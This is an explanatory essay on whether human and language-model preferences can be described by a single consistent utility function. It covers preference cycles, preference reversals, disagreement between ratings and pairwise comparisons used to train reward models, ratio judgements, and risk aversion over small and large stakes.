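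This is good evidence against strong, steady cycles, but much weaker evidence for a stable order. A student who tossed a coin for every choice would pass, because coin tosses match a mixture in which every order is equally likely. Some of the students may have chosen almost at random. One student's choices on a set of gambles fitted the model perfectly but contained 49 cycles, when coin tosses would produce 50 on average. Noise can also hide a real cycle. If a person truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A but chooses against those preferences a third of the time, the proportions are the same as the professor's.

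### Telling real cycles from apparent ones

Later research has not settled how many people have real cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's gambling task. They fitted each person's choices with a simplified model in which people compare gambles one quality at a time. The model fitted most people well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. A mixture of transitive orders could produce the same violations, but there would be no reason to expect them in that direction.

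*Testing Transitivity* lists four possible causes of an apparent cycle: random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and truly cyclic preferences. How much evidence researchers need to tell these apart depends on how they assume preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a preference order afresh for every choice. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this with the assumption that people keep one order for a whole session and sometimes make mistakes. Under that assumption, repeating all three pairs within the session is informative.

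Suppose a person has a firm order of preference but chooses against it by mistake 14% of the time, about the rate for the kidney pair that divided people most evenly. One pass through the three pairs would show a cycle 12% of the time, and two passes would both show the same cycle about 1% of the time. A person whose preferences really are cyclic, with the same error rate, would show that cycle on both passes about 40% of the time. A single cycle in rating data is therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences are cyclic, and a repeated cycle is much stronger evidence.

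### One order across 75 decisions

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, asked how many people follow a single order from start to finish. They gave 308 participants in Britain and Germany choices among seven lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Nine of the 15 menus were pairs, and the rest had three or four lotteries. Everyone saw each menu five times, making 75 decisions, and the researchers paid out one of these at random. Participants could decline to choose, but if the payout fell on that decision, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 0.50 pounds or euros.

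About 26% of participants (80 people) made choices that fitted one order across all 75 decisions. For 46 of them, this was true only when the researchers allowed ties, counting two lotteries as equally good if the person sometimes chose one and sometimes the other. The other 34 people, 11% of participants, fitted an order without any ties.

The other 74% did not necessarily have cycles, because the 26% figure required a perfect record, and choices from larger menus had to agree with choices from smaller ones. When the researchers combined each person's five answers to every pair, about half of the participants violated transitivity, but nobody had a strict cycle. This is limited evidence against cycles, because a strict cycle required the same answer on all five occasions for all three pairs. A person with a real cycle who made an error on one choice in ten would meet that standard only about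 21% of the time. The lotteries also offered only five sets of three in which a cycle could appear, and some of those included a lottery that was plainly worse than another.

The same data give pass rates for the probabilistic conditions:

| Condition | Participants who met it |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 90% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 74% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 50% |

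Half the participants failed a condition that the Bradley–Terry model requires. However, five answers per pair give only a rough estimate of a probability. With that few answers, a person who followed the model exactly, with true rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, would appear to violate the strong condition on about 29% of sets of three. Some of the failures must be sampling error, and the 50% figure probably understates how many people meet the condition.

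People became more consistent with practice, even though they received no feedback. The share who violated transitivity on at least one set of three options fell from 25% in the first round of 15 menus to 12% in the last, while the average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret this as people discovering or constructing their preferences. Remembering earlier answers could have had the same effect, and the first and last rounds presented the menus in the same order.

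### Cycles made by pooling people

Ordinary rating data adds another source of cycles, because different raters often judge different pairs. Suppose three raters see the answers scored earlier, and each cares about only one quality:

- The rater who cares about accuracy ranks them A, B, C.
- The rater who cares about clarity ranks them B, C, A.
- The rater who cares about brevity ranks them C, A, B.

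Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. The single rater who counted wins had the same numbers, because counting wins amounts to holding a vote among the three qualities. The professor's numbers are also the same, with the three classrooms as the voters.

A cycle in pooled data is therefore no evidence that any rater is inconsistent, and because one person's cycle can disappear in a large majority, the lack of a cycle is no evidence that every rater is consistent. To check a rater's consistency, a developer needs that rater's answers to all three pairs. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 pooled sets of choices from earlier experiments, many of which researchers had designed to produce cycles. Only four sets differed significantly from what a mixture of transitive orders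 could produce. This finding doesn't show whether each person's order changes from one choice to the next or different people have different orders.

### A test of language models, not people

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) introduces a test of whether any single set of scores could explain a body of comparisons. The test was applied to seven language models, not to people. Each model compared every pair within four groups of 50: jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, cities by population and isotopes by half-life.

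The test has four steps:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, and rank the items by it.
2. Fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. The curve may have any shape, provided that it never falls as the gap grows and passes through 50% at a gap of zero.
3. Simulate 1,000 new sets of results from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as the real data. This is the null model, which shows how much inconsistency noise alone would produce around one ranking.
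4. Measure how far the real and simulated results fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compare the two.

For three items ranked A, B, C, the shortfall is

$$\max\big(\max(P_{AB}, P_{BC}) - P_{AC},\ 0\big)$$

and the test averages it over all sets of three. The case of 75%, 75% and 60% has a shortfall of 0.15.

The language models had larger shortfalls than the null model in nearly all cases. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues kept the prompt wording and option order fixed, but its size varied widely. It was 0.0002 for one model on city populations, too small to matter in practice, and about 0.09 for another on the runaway-car dilemmas. The test is also approximate, because two pairs with the same gap in underlying score can have different gaps in average win rate. This could explain some of the smaller excesses.

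Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model can explain the results. This holds for models with one fixed score per item and the same noise throughout, but some researchers also use the term for mixtures of orders, which the conclusion does not cover because they can violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues themselves propose a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, which usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model.

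The paper includes human votes on the runaway-car dilemmas from an online project called the Moral Machine. In a mixture model fitted to these votes, one component, with 59% of the weight, corresponds to a preference for protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, to a preference for protecting doctors and executives. But the votes are pooled from many people, so the components may simply correspond to groups of voters who disagree. Running the full test on one person would be hard, because 50 items make 1,225 pairs and each pair needs several answers.

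### Is inconsistency an error?

The classic argument for coherence is that someone whose preferences form a cycle can be made to lose money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with B. She pays a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She now has what she started with and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only against someone who holds all three preferences at once. The professor who changes her meeting place is not vulnerable to it, because her order of preference changes for a good reason.

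People also tend to see their own cycles as mistakes. When one of Tversky's students was shown his choices among the college applicants, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere. Yet when Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small gaps, he called it a reasonable way to choose. He accepted both transitivity and a rule that violates it, so asking whether he stood by his choices would not settle which of the two to give up.

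Judgements on factual questions should form one consistent order. There is one correct order of cities by population, so any cycle contains at least one error. The mixture fitted to one of the language models placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its components and forty-first in the component with the most weight, but Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. This disagreement reflects error rather than differing values. To the extent that raters are judging accuracy, their cycles contain errors too.

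The argument against coherence is strongest where values conflict. It challenges completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. A rater comparing a frank answer to a frightened patient with a gentler, vaguer one may find neither better, without finding them equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to the frank answer, such as a clearer opening sentence, would make it the better of the two. If the rater still cannot choose after that improvement, the two are incomparable, at least for that rater. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that utility functions leave out this possibility, because they give each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

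Dohmen and Gerasimou quote the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who remarked in 1957 that cycles often occur when people force themselves to choose between incomparable options. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information might resolve, and assertive incompleteness, where declining to rank two options may be the right answer. Their own results fit assertive incompleteness to some extent. Most kinds of inconsistency became rarer with practice, but in every round, 15–16% of people declined to choose from at least one menu.

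But the menu that people declined most often had awkward probabilities, such as 62.5%, and the lowest average prizes. Twenty people declined it all five times, and some may have thought it wasn't worth the effort. The lottery choices were also a poor test of conflicting values, because every outcome was an amount of money.

A defender of coherence can reply that incomparability can also leave a person worse off. Somebody who cannot compare the frank answer with the gentle one might swap an improved frank answer for the gentle one, then swap that for the original frank answer, which is worse than the one she started with. She can avoid this without a complete order by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. But her choices then depend on what she gave up before, which a utility function over the answers alone cannot represent.

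A forced choice gives raters no way to report that two answers are incomparable. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people express indifference, and some rating forms already have a tie button. However, a tie records that the rater considers the answers equal, not incomparable.

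## Do comparisons and ratings agree with each other?

In the retests and the searches for cycles, people answered the same kind of question each time. If answers reflect a single utility, they should also agree when the kind of question changes. A person should give a higher rating or price to the option they pick in a direct comparison. Picking one option but giving the other the higher rating or price is called a preference reversal.

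### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce such reversals. One pair was:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Nobody played the bets. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

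In the second experiment, 66 students gave the highest price they would pay to play each bet, instead of a selling price. In the third, 14 students played for money. They answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the third. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise played it. This rule gives students a reason not to exaggerate, because someone who values a bet at $4 but asks for $6 would miss an offer of $5.

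The psychologists then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). A professional dealer ran the game, and 44 people played 53 complete games for their own money, with chips worth 5 to 25 cents each.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
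|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 51% | 12% | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 53% | 39% | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real money | 57% | 30% | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 47% | 14% | 81% | 10% |

The students' choices were not random, although the first row alone could come from noise. If every student preferred the long shot but chose by tossing a coin, about half would choose the safer bet and few would price it higher. In the second experiment, however, students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and only 34% when it carried the smaller one. Students in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. Among those who chose the safer bet, the ratings were about the same whether they later reversed (3.10 on a four-point scale) or did not (3.06).

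The effect persisted when Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to remove it with real payments and other changes to the method. Many economists had doubted that it would survive proper payments and careful instructions. The usual measure of reversals was even higher with payment, but it counts reversals as a share of the people who chose the safer bet, so it can rise even if no more people reverse. For example, if 40 of the 60 people who choose the safer bet reverse, the rate is 67%. If payment leads ten of the other 20 to favour the long shot in both tasks, the rate becomes 40 out of 50, or 80%.

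*The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) varied incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox with reducing how often preference reversals occurred.

### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that because a price is an amount of money, people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They adjust too little, so they overprice long shots. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the bets' average payout, while prices for the safer bets averaged 7 cents below theirs.

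In the second experiment, people also used different features of the bets when pricing them than when choosing between them. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55 across 49 pairs), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to choices (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) but not prices.

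Asking too much when selling seems to explain only part of the reversals. Sellers are used to asking for more than they will accept, and a gambler might ask too much in order to keep playing. Reversals were less common when players named buying prices, which suggests that selling habits contribute. The casino game also included unfavourable bets, where players named the amount they would pay to avoid playing. Asking too much for every bet would have made reversals less likely here, but players offered too much to avoid the long shots, which had large possible losses. When they chose the long shot, they still gave the safer bet the better price 76% of the time. The researchers had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs, mostly because players treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid, so this result is less secure than the one for favourable bets.

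Reversals could also come from cyclic preferences. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. If her prices match what she would choose, she prefers the long shot to a sure $5, the $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot, which is a cycle. But if she would take the $5 over the long shot, her choices are transitive and she has overpriced the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), concluded that intransitivity could not adequately explain the reversals and that overpricing of long shots was the main cause. They attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. They used the same idea to explain a reversal they found in choices about when to receive money.

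The gambling experiments show that changing the form of a question can reverse the order of two options, but they leave open whether ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers will conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1968 that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, as their choices did. Ratings therefore resembled choices, and prices were the exception. A quality score from 1 to 7 also does not share units with accuracy, clarity or length, so scale compatibility does not predict which of these should gain weight.

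### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the first large test of whether ratings and comparisons of a language model's outputs agree. The researchers used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen raters scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the answers in each pair and could call a tie, though they were asked on the form to do so sparingly. Four people judged each item in each format. The researchers combined three of the four judgements and checked whether the two formats produced the same verdict.

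| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The verdicts matched on 40.6% of the pairs and differed on 59.4%, the source of the paper's headline figure of 60%. One format produced a tie and the other a winner on 45.0% of all pairs. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14.2%. Ties are common when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 7 and most answers get more than 4. If the researchers rounded average scores to whole numbers here, as they did elsewhere in the paper, the rounding created more ties.

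Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between raters also contributes to the 59.4% disagreement rate. Bansal and colleagues measured rater disagreement for comparisons alone by checking a fourth rater's verdict against the combined verdict of the other three. They found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because a single rater's verdict is noisier than a combined one. Two combined verdicts in the same format would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the format may matter, but the 59.4% does not show how much.

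Having one language model judge in both formats avoids the problem of different raters. GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs by both rating and comparison, and the two formats gave different verdicts on 58% of them. Most of the mismatches again involved a tie, and about 9% of all pairs had opposite winners. The researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, which made ties more common.

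Comparisons and ratings also disagreed more often on close pairs. The two options' average scores differed by 1.58 points when both formats picked the same winner and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. Noisy judgements of a single underlying utility would also produce this pattern.

### What raters paid attention to

According to the abstract, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons. The examples with raters' explanations don't show this. In one, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling" and naming each person only once. The first answer was a short question without a blank. The second broke several rules and was a rambling story about sharing an orange. People who scored the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because of the broken rules. Two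 of the three people who compared them preferred the second, one because it made the question easy to answer and the other because it was more interesting.

People may check a single answer against the instructions, but look for whatever distinguishes two answers when they see them together. If both answers break the instructions, the instructions may no longer seem useful for choosing between them. However, a handful of examples with three raters in each format can't establish this. The researchers also asked people to score both answers side by side, using the same 1-to-7 scale as the separate ratings. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings on 58% of the pairs. Seeing the answers together may have changed what people noticed, but the paper gives no figure for how often a second set of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

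### Which trained model looks better?

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human raters judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, Alpaca answers chosen without a reward model won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Answers selected by the rating-trained model won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%.

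When people scored the answers separately instead, the rating-trained model came out slightly ahead, improving on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. The comparison-trained model's clear lead therefore disappears under ratings, but the human results don't show that each format strongly favours its own model.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model, the reversal was larger. The rating-trained model led by 5.7 points under ratings, and the comparison-trained model led by 3.4 points under comparisons. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned how GPT-3.5 judges in one format. The researchers ruled out different training losses as an explanation. When they converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained both models with the Bradley–Terry loss, each model still did better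 under the format in which its labels were collected.

### When the same raters do both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), each rater saw a request with two answers, scored both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The differences in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preferences. This is much closer agreement than in the earlier study, but the design encouraged it, because raters could see both answers while scoring and could remember their scores when they compared the answers. The researchers also used only the three most similar of the three to five preferences collected for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart.

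When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the combined preference still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons detect differences too fine for a five-point scale. They may be right, but forced guesses could produce similar numbers, because raters could not call a tie, although they could reject both answers as invalid. If each rater tossed a coin to decide which answer was "slightly better", three raters would all agree 25% of the time, and otherwise their average would round to no preference. With more than three raters, only the three most similar preferences were kept, so coin tosses would produce a combined preference 62.5% of the time with four raters and every time with five.

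The researchers also used the matched data to compare reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on comparisons of the same answers. Each reward model started from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, each with one answer labelled as better.

| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
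| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength used as a margin | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, strength used as a weight | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The rating-trained models learned to predict the scores directly. "Winner only" is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The margin version pushes the winner's score further above the loser's when raters state a stronger preference. The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". If 75 raters call A slightly better and 25 call B much better, the ordinary loss gives A a score 1.10 higher than B's, but the weighted loss counts each vote for B three times, so the two answers get equal scores.

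On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings and the best model trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 percentage points, too little to show that one format is better. Discarding the strength of preference lowered the score more, by 1.2 points, and using both kinds of data gave the best result in the table. RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two answers in the right order, so these results don't show which method more accurately predicts how much better one answer is than the other.

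In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted ratings into comparisons and found that these comparisons were relatively poor data for training Bradley–Terry models. They suggest that people apply different expectations when they score answers individually.

### How many times better?

In a ratio comparison, a person judges how many times as valuable one option is as another, so the answer shows both which option is more valuable and by how much. These answers can be checked against each other. If A is 10 times as valuable as B, and B is 10 times as valuable as C, then A should be 100 times as valuable as C. If the person instead says A is 20 times as valuable as C, that contradicts the other two answers, even though all three fit the order A, B, C.

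In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to compare 15 pieces of writing. These ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and the comparisons took each researcher an hour or two. Sempere's app sorted the items as people answered, so they could not enter a cyclic order. The exercise therefore tests only whether they were consistent about how much more valuable one item was than another.

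The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how large the gaps were. One researcher's top item was worth about 130,000 times as much as the bottom one (5.1 orders of magnitude), while another's was worth about four trillion times as much (12.6 orders). Answers from the same person also conflicted. Misha Yagudin compared neighbouring items in a chain of four and gave ratios of 2, 100 and 2, which imply that the last item is worth 400 times the first, but when he compared those two directly he answered 33. In one of Gavin Leech's conflicts, his direct answer was 10 and the implied ratio was 50,000.

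Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, fitted a statistical model to the same data and reached a more favourable view. Ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the model can treat each answer as a difference between two values plus noise:

$$\ln(\text{stated ratio of } A \text{ to } B) = u_A - u_B + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent the person is. Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit to choices, this model can estimate gaps and noise separately, because people state directly how large the gaps are. For five of the six researchers, $\sigma$ was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's $\sigma$ was 2.22, a factor of about 9, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four outliers.

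Yagudin's conflict between 400 and 33 looks less serious by this measure. Four noisy answers contribute to it, each with a $\sigma$ of 0.87, so their combined noise has a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log scale. The discrepancy is $\ln(400/33) \approx 2.5$, and this much noise would produce one at least as large about 15% of the time. Leech's discrepancy is 8.5, far too large for the same amount of ordinary noise to explain.

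Errors of this size are small compared with values that span millions or trillions, but they would matter when choosing between two projects of similar worth. Some of the inconsistency may come from participants not knowing the facts rather than from unstable values. One participant, Linch Zhang, commented that he had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made unless he had thought about it deeply. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant in the questions.

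A follow-up exercise compared two methods of eliciting the relative value of nine grants for AI safety research. In the first, participants gave ratio comparisons. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, then compared the reference grants with a larger common reference, a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, the two methods produced 90% ranges that did not overlap for the same person and grant. The ranges were often narrow, so overconfidence probably explains part of the disagreement.

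### What rescaling could fix

A monotone rescaling changes the numbers but keeps their order. It could reconcile ratings with comparisons when both rank the answers the same way and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. For example, if raters put all the good answers between 5 and 7, stretching the top of the scale could make the gaps between ratings match how strongly raters say they prefer one answer to another.

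Rescaling cannot separate two answers with the same rating, so it cannot resolve the conflict in the 27.5% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' data where the ratings tied but the comparison picked a winner. A finer rating scale might separate them. Where the comparison was a tie but the ratings differed, merging neighbouring scores could remove some of the conflict, but it would also erase differences on which the two formats agreed.

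Rescaling can correct some failures of the ratio check, but not Yagudin's or Leech's. Yagudin answered 33 for the whole chain and 100 for its middle step, so any rescaling that keeps 33 below 100 makes the whole smaller than one of its parts. Leech's answers have the same problem, because he gave a direct answer of 10 for a chain that includes a single step of 10,000. If Yagudin had instead answered 150 for the whole chain, he might just have been understating large ratios in a regular way, which rescaling could correct.

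A monotone rescaling preserves the order of the options, so it cannot remove a preference reversal, where the two formats rank them in opposite orders. The students who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher showed such a reversal, and Bansal and colleagues' raters picked opposite winners in the two formats on 14.2% of pairs. In the gambling experiments, the same people gave both answers and reversed mostly in one direction, so the change of format probably caused the reversals. Some of the 14.2%, however, may arise only because different people were asked.

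## Does one utility function explain choices over small and large sums of money?

A person who ranks options consistently may still treat small and large amounts in ways that no single utility function describes. Economists have tested this mostly with gambles for money, because they can set the sums exactly and, within limits, pay them out.

### How a curve represents caution

Suppose a woman's utility for a sum of money is its square root, so $100 has a utility of 10 and $25 has a utility of 5. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. She would take any sure amount above $25 over the coin toss, even though the toss pays $50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion. It comes from a fall in marginal utility, the utility that one more dollar adds, as a person gets richer. In her case, the first $25 adds 5 units of utility, and it takes another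 $75 to add 5 more.

In the traditional theory, utility depends on total wealth, and a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short stretch. If the same woman owns $20,000, she will risk losing $100 on a coin toss if she could win at least about $100.25. Yet many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. A curve over total wealth can explain that refusal only if it bends much more sharply than the square root.

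### What a small refusal implies about large sums

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) shows how sharply a utility function would have to bend to explain refusing a small gamble. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110 at every level of wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. Let $m$ be the average marginal utility of the last \$100 she owns, so losing it lowers her utility by $100m$. Since she refuses the gamble, gaining \$110 must raise her utility by at most $100m$. The average marginal utility of those 110 dollars is therefore at most $\frac{10}{11}m$, which is at least one eleventh lower than $m$.

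Now suppose she is $110 richer. The last $100 she owns is the upper part of that $110, so it too is worth at most $\frac{10}{11}m$ per dollar. She still refuses the gamble, so the next $110 is worth at most $\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 m$ per dollar. Repeating the step gives a limit on the value of any gain:

$$110m\left[\frac{10}{11} + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^3 + \dots\right] = 1100m$$

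For losses, the same argument runs downwards. The first $110 she could lose is worth at least $m$ per dollar, and each further $110 is worth at least 10% more per dollar than the last. Nine steps cover $990:

$$110m\left(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^8\right) \approx 1494m$$

Losing $1,000 therefore lowers her utility by at least about $1490m$, while no gain can raise it by more than $1100m$. She must then refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

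This result relies heavily on the person refusing the small gamble at every level of wealth, which an experiment at one level cannot establish. But the refusal does not have to hold at unlimited wealth. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a risk-averse person refuses the small gamble only while she has less than $300,000. At any wealth below $290,000, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

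### Gains and losses instead of total wealth

One reply is that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses relative to their current wealth, and that losses count for more than gains. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. A person then refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the loss counts as $200. She refuses it at every level of wealth, since her reference point changes with her wealth. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,100, so this account doesn't predict the absurd refusal.

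*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises Cox and Sadiraj's related reply that Rabin's problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If the utility function applies only to the money at stake, refusing a gamble at many levels of wealth is no more informative than refusing it once, and the steps in Rabin's derivation no longer follow from one another.

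In both replies, utility no longer depends only on a person's final wealth. Someone who reaches $20,000 by gaining $100 is pleased, while someone who reaches it by losing $100 is not. One function may still describe both people's choices, but its input has to be the change in wealth, so a researcher has to know what each person treats as the starting point.

### Why other risks matter

Even loss aversion cannot explain the refusals if people take into account the other risks they face, such as a changing share portfolio or possible medical bills. Mu and colleagues call these background risk. Suppose a woman is uncertain how much wealth she will have at the end of the year, and hopes to reach some target. Winning the small gamble lifts her to the target if she would otherwise have finished up to $110 short. Losing it puts her below the target if she would otherwise have finished less than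 $100 above it. If her possible wealth is spread widely enough, she is more likely to finish within $110 below the target than within $100 above it, so accepting the gamble makes her more likely to reach the target.

When this holds for every possible target, accepting the gamble is better by first-order stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and cares only about the probabilities of ending up with different amounts, should then accept, however much they dislike risk or loss. Mu and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the gamble has a positive average payoff and the background risk is large enough. If the background risk has a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, the condition on its scale $\lambda$ is

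$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{100/\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-110/\lambda} \le 1$$

This requires $\lambda$ to be at least about $1,101, a standard deviation of $1,557. For comparison, Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation for $100,000 in an American share index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. The required standard deviation depends on the shape of the risk, and is $10,498 for normally distributed wealth with a mean of $100,000 and a legal or practical floor at zero.

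In *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2008) had already extended Rabin's argument to more general theories of choice, showing that abandoning expected utility does not by itself solve the problem. Mu and colleagues reach their result without assuming anything about how people treat large gambles.

They conclude that people who refuse small favourable gambles while facing substantial background risk either violate dominance or evaluate the gamble separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. They consider narrow framing more plausible. In a survey they cite, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, refused a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. A utility function over total wealth is unlikely to have produced those refusals, and the clients probably considered the gamble apart from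 their wealth.

### Ten choices at four scales

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) measured how people's choices changed as the sums grew. They gave people ten choices between a safer option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both options had the same chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

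| Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose A in the first four rows and B in the other six. Choosing A, the safer option, more than four times indicates risk aversion. Most people switched once from A to B, and those who switched back usually did so near their crossover point.

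The 212 participants, students and business school faculty, first completed the menu with the original sums. Most then completed it twice more with every sum multiplied by 20, 50 or 90, first without payment and then for cash. Some at the 20-fold scale completed only one of these two large menus. At the 90-fold scale, option A paid $180 or $144, and option B paid $346.50 or $9. One randomly drawn row determined the payment from each paid menu. Participants had to give up their winnings from the first menu to play for the large sums, and all of them agreed.

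| Scale | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not asked |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became much more cautious when the large sums were real, but hardly changed when they were hypothetical. Of the 93 people who made both real and hypothetical choices at the 20-fold scale, 44 made more safe choices for real money and 7 made fewer. Six of the 18 people at the 90-fold scale chose the safe option in every row except the last, where option B was certain to pay more.

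A change in wealth does not seem to explain the caution. When participants answered the original menu again at the end, their answers were close to their first ones, and the amount they had just won made almost no difference. Growing experience with the menu cannot easily explain why they went back to similar answers, though they might have repeated their first answers to appear consistent.

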